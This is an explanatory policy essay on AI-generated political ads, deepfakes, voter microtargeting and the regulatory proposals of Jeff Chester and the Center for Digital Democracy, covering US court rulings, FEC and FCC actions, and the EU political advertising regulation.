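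A *deepfake* is a realistic fake that shows someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Chester appears to have made no public statement about political deepfakes. About 40 organisations signed Public Citizen's *2024 FCC AI Deepfakes Disclosure Sign-On Letter* (2024), which supported labels on AI-made political ads, but the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) is not among them. In CDD's letter (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission about connected TV, Chester raised generative AI in marketing but did not mention elections. Chester (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that generative AI and big technology companies would "undermine democracy", but did not mention faked candidates.

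The fakes mattered less in 2024 than many people had feared. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Siwei Lyu, who studies digital forgeries at the University at Buffalo, said AI's influence faded partly because people who wanted to mislead voters had other ways to do it. Some companies had also restricted the use of their tools. OpenAI, for example, banned campaigns from using its services and blocked users from generating images of real people. A report from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on 20 interviews with consultants, AI vendors and others, describes a few campaigns that used the technology conspicuously, including one with a fully synthetic robocaller. These campaigns all lost, though they got plenty of press coverage.

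Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, also concluded that AI had not decided the 2024 elections. They argued that attention to its misuse in elections can distract people from its other harms, and that alarm about it could lower trust in democracy. The first point is compatible with Chester's concerns about data collection, but the second is a fair caution against writing of "millions" of manipulative ads that might appear.

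Two years later, AI-made ads were much more common. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on them. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reported at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gave the slightly higher count in October. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. About 69% of the ads carried no notice of AI use.

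Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put total spending on political ads at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the known AI ads account for roughly 3%. The true share is certainly higher. The researchers look for AI notices, news reports and images that seem artificial, then try to confirm that AI was used. This method finds an obvious fake of a senator far more easily than a script drafted by a chatbot or a background that software changed for viewers in Erie. The count is therefore good evidence about visible AI but very weak evidence about the personalised versions that worry Chester.

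One of the best-known ads came from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. It showed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, reading aloud social-media posts he had written years earlier. The posts were real, but Talarico never filmed the video. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. Like the Trump campaign's "super predators" ads in 2016, the ad used an opponent's own words, but a viewer who missed the label would believe that Talarico had chosen to repeat them on camera.

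Campaigns had been wary of such ads for fear of a hostile reaction from the press and the public, but by June 2026 PolitiFact saw signs that this was changing. Campaigns have a financial reason to use them. In a Higher Ground Labs test reported in the consultants' newsletter, teams that knew how to use AI made ads as persuasive as those from all-human teams. Researchers at New York University found that people trusted an ad less when it carried an AI label. If that holds generally, sponsors have a good reason to leave the label off unless the law requires it.

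The most important uses of AI may not be publicly known yet. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the public might not learn of them until 2027 or later, and recalled that Trump's 2016 campaign disparaged data while relying on it heavily. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it isn't evidence that hidden uses have had large effects. The history of Cambridge Analytica suggests that they may prove less impressive than rumoured.

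### Can AI persuade voters?

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran an early test of AI-written microtargeting in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In an experiment with 8,587 participants, GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, used the demographic and political details some people had provided to write each of them a message on a political issue. Others received a message that GPT-4 had written without such details. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving the model more details did not make its messages more persuasive.

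In this test, GPT-4 could produce a persuasive argument cheaply, and adding personal details of the kind that campaigns pay for did not make the argument detectably more persuasive. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might make better use of the same information.

### Chatbot data and TikTok

CDD's work since the 2024 report has mostly concerned commerce, including its campaign against Meta's use of chatbot conversations. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's exchanges with its AI on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to choose ads and other content for them. CDD and 35 other signatories asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan. Chester (2026), in *The FTC’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Surveillance/Personalized Pricing*, rejected the idea that telling shoppers about personalised prices is enough to protect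 them.

They objected because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and state of mind, and Meta had not asked users to opt in. Chester was a press contact for the letter's announcement, which quotes CDD's deputy director, Katharina Kopp, as saying that the practice would speed up a race among companies to do the same. The announcement does not mention elections, but the practice is relevant to them because campaigns also buy ads from Meta, and someone who confides in a chatbot may reveal fears that a data broker could only guess at. However, the evidence that tailoring adds little also applies here, so the privacy complaint is again the stronger one.

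Chester discussed political influence in *Trump's TikTok Deal Would Further Entrench Big Tech Surveillance*, an article published on 10 October 2025, though most of it is about commerce. He argues that TikTok collects data and sells access to its users in the same way as Meta and Google, so replacing its Chinese owner with American investors would not change the business. He considers the American companies as serious a threat as the Chinese government, which had been the main worry in Washington.

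The political part of the article is about who those investors would be. Oracle, chaired by Trump's ally Larry Ellison, was to help run the new company. Ellison's son David had just acquired Paramount, which owns CBS, and Chester feared that the family would buy CNN's parent company next. He asked readers to imagine these businesses working together to support Trump's movement, using data on each viewer to "influence their political perspectives". This differs from his earlier argument, in which any campaign could rent the targeting system. An owner can favour one side without buying an ad, by changing what the system recommends or what a newsroom covers.

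The sale went through on 22 January 2026, according to JURIST's *Why Transferring TikTok to US Control Misses the Point*. Oracle took 15% of the new company. Ellison owned about 41% of Oracle, which gives him an indirect stake of only about 6%, although Oracle's role in running the system may matter more than its shares. The company told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that it had not yet begun retraining the recommendation algorithm (*Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*), so Chester's prediction was still untested. But one Democratic consultant was already asking whether TikTok deserved much more effort. If others decide it doesn't, its users will hear less from Democrats whether or not the new owners change anything.

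## Chester's proposals for regulating political advertising

In 2017, Chester and Montgomery proposed to restrain campaigns indirectly, by regulating the companies that supply their data. Because any rule about political speech has to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, they looked to consumer privacy law. Congress would limit what data the online advertising industry may collect and how companies may use it. People would decide, for instance through an opt-in, whether data on their finances, health, location, race or ethnicity could go into an ad profile. Chester and Montgomery also called for rules to keep psychographic targeting and lookalike modelling fair, but did not say what those rules should be. Campaigns would have no new obligations, but they would have much less data about each voter to buy.

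Congress still hasn't passed such a law. California has one, but it relies mainly on residents to opt out.

Two years later, Chester and Montgomery proposed rules for campaigns. Voters would have to opt in before anyone could use "any of their information" for political purposes, and campaigns would face limits on how much data they could gather and from where. Campaigns, platforms and networks would have to disclose every ad and data practice they used, along with the ad variants produced by dynamic creative optimisation or similar AI tools. Campaigns would also be barred from using "inherently manipulative" techniques and would face spending limits.

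Chester and Montgomery offered these proposals as an agenda for advocates and policymakers to explore. They left out details a legislator would need, such as which agency would enforce the rules, which techniques the ban would cover and how low the spending limit would be. None of the four proposals has become federal law.

Chester (2022), in *It's Time for Smart Regulation of Streaming TV Election Advertising*, applied the agenda to streaming. He proposed that campaigns disclose how they built their ads, including what data brokers supplied and how software analysed a voter's viewing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would write strong privacy rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, would hold an inquiry, and the states would act through their own campaign and privacy laws. Chester also wanted rules against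 false claims in streaming ads. Such rules are legally much riskier, since federal courts have struck down state laws against lying in campaigns, including Ohio's in 2016.

In *How TV Watches Us*, Chester and Montgomery went further on data but were vaguer about elections. They wanted to ban connected-TV companies from collecting more data than they need to run the service. They also suggested contextual advertising, which matches an ad to the programme instead of the viewer. For political ads, they asked journalists, advocacy groups and regulators to investigate and to call for "effective safeguards", but did not say what those safeguards should be.

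The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) sent the report to the FTC in October 2024 and asked for an investigation on antitrust, consumer-protection and privacy grounds. Its letter to the FCC added concerns about who controls the programmes that viewers can find. Its letters to California's privacy agency and attorney general enclosed a legal memo arguing that the industry was probably breaking state privacy law. None of the four letters mentions elections.

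Neither federal agency is known to have opened the broad inquiry CDD wanted. President Trump ended the FTC's bipartisan membership in March 2025, and Chester called the commission a "lapdog" the next day. California's attorney general began a sweep of streaming services months before CDD wrote to him, and he reached a $530,000 settlement with Sling TV in October 2025.

### Why the existing remedies looked too weak

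In 2017, the online advertising industry's trade association asked Congress to let companies police themselves. Chester and Montgomery responded that industry codes rarely challenge the practices of the companies that write them, and lack effective ways to hold anyone accountable. Facebook's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal soon became an example. The company closed a service that let advertisers target users with data from brokers such as Acxiom, but advertisers could still bring brokers' data to Facebook themselves, and the data firm LiveRamp told its customers they had "nothing to fear".

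In late 2019, Twitter banned political ads, while Google limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and postal code. Facebook kept its targeting tools and continued to exempt politicians from fact-checking. Yablon (2020), in *Political Advertising, Digital Platforms, and the Deficiences of Self-Regulation*, called Facebook's approach in some ways "the antithesis of Twitter's". Chester and Montgomery doubted that these policies would much change how campaigns worked, because each company had set its own rules and other firms could offer ways around them. Companies can also reverse their policies, as Twitter, renamed X under Elon Musk, did when it readmitted political ads in 2023. Google's limits were still in force for the 2024 election.

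An ad library is a platform's public archive of the political ads it has run. In 2019, Facebook's library showed an ad's cost, how often it appeared, and the age, gender and state of the people who saw it. A journalist could learn that an ad had reached middle-aged women in Pennsylvania, but not that the campaign had uploaded a list of people to target, or that others had seen the ad because their data resembled that of people on the list. The library also didn't show how the campaign had tested and altered the ad. In 2022 the company, now called Meta, added a summary of the kinds of targeting each advertiser used.

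Many ads never reach these archives. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Facebook Announces New Political Ad Regulations*, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, had reported spending at least $450,000 on digital ads in 2020. The center, which campaigns for stricter election law, found none of those ads in the archives of Facebook, Google, Snapchat or Reddit. In *New CLC Report Highlights Digital Transparency Loopholes in the 2020 Elections*, the center traced just 4% of the digital spending that two secretly funded Democratic groups had reported.

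Streaming services published even less. Wesleyan Media Project's *Tracking Digital Political Advertising* (2023) lists six that sold political ads, including Hulu, Roku and Peacock. None published how much campaigns spent, and only Roku gave basic information about the ads' content.

The Honest Ads Act, a bill first introduced in 2017, would make large platforms keep a public file on each political ad, showing who bought it, when it ran, what it cost and "a description of the targeted audience". Chester and Montgomery called it and a broader election bill overdue first steps that would not regulate the data business. They doubted that either would pass soon, and neither has. Some members of Congress tried to restrict targeting itself. Axios' *New calls to curtail tech's targeted political advertising* (2020) reports on a House bill that would have allowed targeting only by age, gender and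 location, much like Google's policy. That bill did not pass either.

### Does disclosure work?

Chester's statements about disclosure are hard to reconcile. In 2019, he and Montgomery demanded full disclosure "at the very least". In September 2026, he responded to an FTC proposal that shops tell customers about personalised pricing, in which a shop uses data about a customer to decide what to charge. In his comment, which appears on the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Consumer* page, he wrote that "decades of scholarly research show that disclosure doesn't work" and called it a "well-known deceptive practice".

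The positions are easier to reconcile when one considers who would use the information. A shopper who learns that her price is personalised still can't see what others pay, and has to protect herself. The disclosure Chester wants for political ads is mostly for people whose job is to investigate. He wrote in 2022 that journalists and campaign watchdogs must be able to review the ads, and according to the 2019 paper, ad archives burden ordinary users but help such groups. In one small example, the Campaign Legal Center was able to expose the gap in the platforms' voluntary archives because the law had required the Senate Leadership Fund to report its spending.

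The clearest statement of the position is a press release about AI advertising aimed at children, published on the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Citizen* page on 13 August 2026. It says disclosure "should be required, but it is a floor". It also says companies should reveal what their systems are built to maximise, so that regulators, researchers and advocates can examine them, and that the law should ban the most harmful uses.

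This view is coherent, but it isn't what Chester wrote in September. If disclosure simply "doesn't work", there is little reason to demand it from campaigns. Carrella and colleagues found that the pop-up warnings they tested on voters failed to remove the advantage of tailored ads, but this doesn't show that disclosure to investigators is useless.

Chester's position on consent has moved further. In 2019, he and Montgomery wanted voters to have a right to opt in. In 2024, they wrote that opt-outs, and even opt-ins, "simply do not work". CDD had criticised this kind of remedy before the 2019 paper. It told the first Trump administration that a model of privacy "self-management" treats privacy as a commodity that individuals trade away, according to Next TV's *CDD to Trump Administration*. The later proposal, to stop unnecessary collection altogether, is more consistent with that criticism,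 but it is harder to apply to campaigns than to television. A streaming service needs certain data to deliver a film, whereas a campaign can always argue that one more fact about a voter would help persuade her.

### The First Amendment

The constitutional objection applies differently to each of the 2019 demands and is clearest for limits on spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on what candidates may spend, reasoning that they must spend money to reach voters. The Court would have to overrule that decision before Congress could impose such limits, and Chester and Montgomery don't offer a way around this.

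A less obvious problem with the opt-in rule is that it would single out political speakers by requiring consent for political uses of data but not commercial ones. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that similarly singled out drug companies, barring them from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing while allowing other uses of the same records. Political speakers have a stronger claim to protection than commercial ones. The 2017 plan is safer because it would limit data collection regardless of purpose.

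Disclosure laws have fared better, and the Court has repeatedly upheld those that make political spenders identify themselves. But in December 2019, the month Chester and Montgomery's paper came out, a federal appeals court ruled for newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law requiring websites to publish details of the political ads they carried. Judges may be less willing to uphold disclosure rules for publishers of political ads than for buyers.

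Chester and Montgomery reply that a growing number of legal scholars doubt whether data-driven marketing deserves the same protection as other political speech. They quote Burkell and Regan, who hold that campaigns microtarget in the interests "not of informing, or even persuading voters" but of appealing to their non-rational biases. This is a weak answer to the objection. It assumes that campaigns exploit such biases, but there is little evidence that they do, and politicians appealed to fear and pride long before they had databases. Chester and Montgomery gave a better reply earlier, which was to regulate the commercial data and leave the speech alone.

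### Small campaigns

Restricting targeting could also help incumbents who are already well known and have rich donors, because they can manage without it. Baiocco makes this argument in *Benefits of "Microtargeting"*, written for the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes most regulation of political speech. A challenger with little money cannot afford to address a whole state. Targeting lets her find the few thousand people who care about her issue, ask them for small donations and remind them to vote. She can also reach voters in Spanish or Vietnamese without paying to show the ad to people who won't understand it. Baiocco adds that campaigns have always chosen their audiences, as when canvassers visit only some homes.

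Chester and Montgomery's own paper partly supports this. It quotes a newsletter in which Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, complained that under Google's limits "we'll have to spend more to find and reach our intended audiences". Nearly half the presidential ads that Allcott and colleagues counted on Facebook in 2020 were for fundraising, which also fits Baiocco's account.

In his 2022 essay, Chester argues that making targeted ads on streaming television as effective as possible will probably take "serious amounts of money" for data, analysis and distribution. He also warns that a few companies control access to the audiences. For example, the manufacturer LG and the cable company Altice had announced an exclusive partnership offering political clients access to 30 million households. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found that rich campaigns gain most from testing ads.

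Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different tools. Targeting by district, language or issue is cheap, and a newcomer would struggle without it. Buying a household's viewing history and testing hundreds of ads on it is expensive. Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from matching a message to more than one attribute, so a rule that allowed simple targeting but stopped campaigns from buying consumer profiles might hurt a small campaign very little. The 2019 demand for consent is much broader. Read literally, "any of their information" includes the public voter file, so a challenger would need Denise's permission before using her party registration to decide whether to send her a leaflet.

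### Defining manipulation

Campaigns must be able to tell in advance what a ban on manipulative techniques forbids. If the ban is vague, cautious campaigns will drop lawful ads, and officials can use it against their opponents. Chester has particular reason to worry about such misuse, given his view of the present FTC. Banning dynamic optimisation by name would not help either, because it can improve a reminder to vote as easily as an attack ad.

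Chester and Montgomery do not define "inherently manipulative" in their 2019 proposals. They come closest when they distinguish between encouraging people to vote and discouraging them. That distinction is easy to apply to an ad that gives a false polling date, but hard to apply to the "super predators" ads and most negative advertising, which may persuade some people to switch sides and others to stay home. A regulator would have to prove what the campaign intended, and few campaigns tell reporters their plans the way Trump's did in 2016.

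In 2022, Chester gave the more specific example of using neuroscience to test whether an ad works on the subconscious. CDD's August 2026 proposals are even more precise. They would ban companies from optimising for how persuadable a child is, from inferring a child's emotions for commercial purposes, and from feeding the measured results back into the system. The proposals list what the software may not do, so they do not need to define manipulation. But CDD wrote them for advertising to children, and they would not transfer easily to adults and elections, because most of what a campaign does is look for persuadable people.

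### What lawmakers have done instead

American officials have mostly focused on the content of AI-made ads and have done little about the data used to target them. In July 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to confirm that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI content in campaign ads. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and declined to open a rulemaking on 19 September 2024.

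Cooksey, in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, argued that the FEC lacked the authority to make the rule. The law forbids a candidate to put out a damaging message that falsely appears to come from an opponent or another party. The FEC had applied it to Matta Tuchman's 2000 Republican House campaign, which sent a letter on what looked like Democratic Party stationery and revealed the real sender only in tiny print on the envelope's back flap. A faked video of an opponent generally falls outside the ban if the ad correctly states who paid for it. Cooksey also pointed out that the rule would not bind outside groups. The rule would probably not have stopped the Talarico video, which came from a party committee.

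His legal argument is strong, and Public Citizen had itself conceded that any rule would have limited reach. His claim that campaigns used too little AI to justify a rule is much less convincing now that researchers have counted well over a hundred campaign ads that use it. He also relied on voluntary action by technology companies, the remedy that Chester and Montgomery had rejected in 2017.

The FCC proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters and cable companies disclose AI-generated content in political ads. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2024) strongly supported the plan. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called it "deeply concerning" and quoted the FCC's remark that AI can help small campaigns reach larger audiences. The proposal left out streaming services, and the FCC had not adopted it when its leadership changed in January 2025. CDD told the agency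 in its October 2024 letter that disclosing the use of AI would be "insufficient" without action on data and targeting.

More than two dozen states have passed laws on deceptive AI in elections. Most require a label, while Texas and Minnesota prohibit some deepfakes shortly before a vote. Such laws are vulnerable to legal challenges. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign ad, challenged two California laws from 2024. One restricted deceptive AI content about candidates and required labels on parodies, and the other made large platforms remove or label such content. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the first under the First Amendment and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling does not apply to laws on data collection, so it does not affect Chester's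 2017 plan.

The European Union has come much closer to adopting what Chester and Montgomery proposed in 2019, though there is no evidence that they influenced it. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each ad must carry a label showing who paid for it, which vote it concerns and whether it was targeted. Anyone who uses personal data to target a political ad online must have collected it from the person concerned, with explicit consent given separately for political advertising, so a campaign could not buy Denise's record from a broker for this purpose. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions.

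Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying that the rules were too difficult and uncertain to apply. This stopped the targeting but also removed the two largest online sellers of cheap political ads. The consent rule may not have been the only reason, since the regulation also defines political advertising broadly and requires detailed records. Still, if the companies did the same in the United States, Baiocco's challenger would lose her cheapest way to buy an audience, while her opponent could keep buying television ads.
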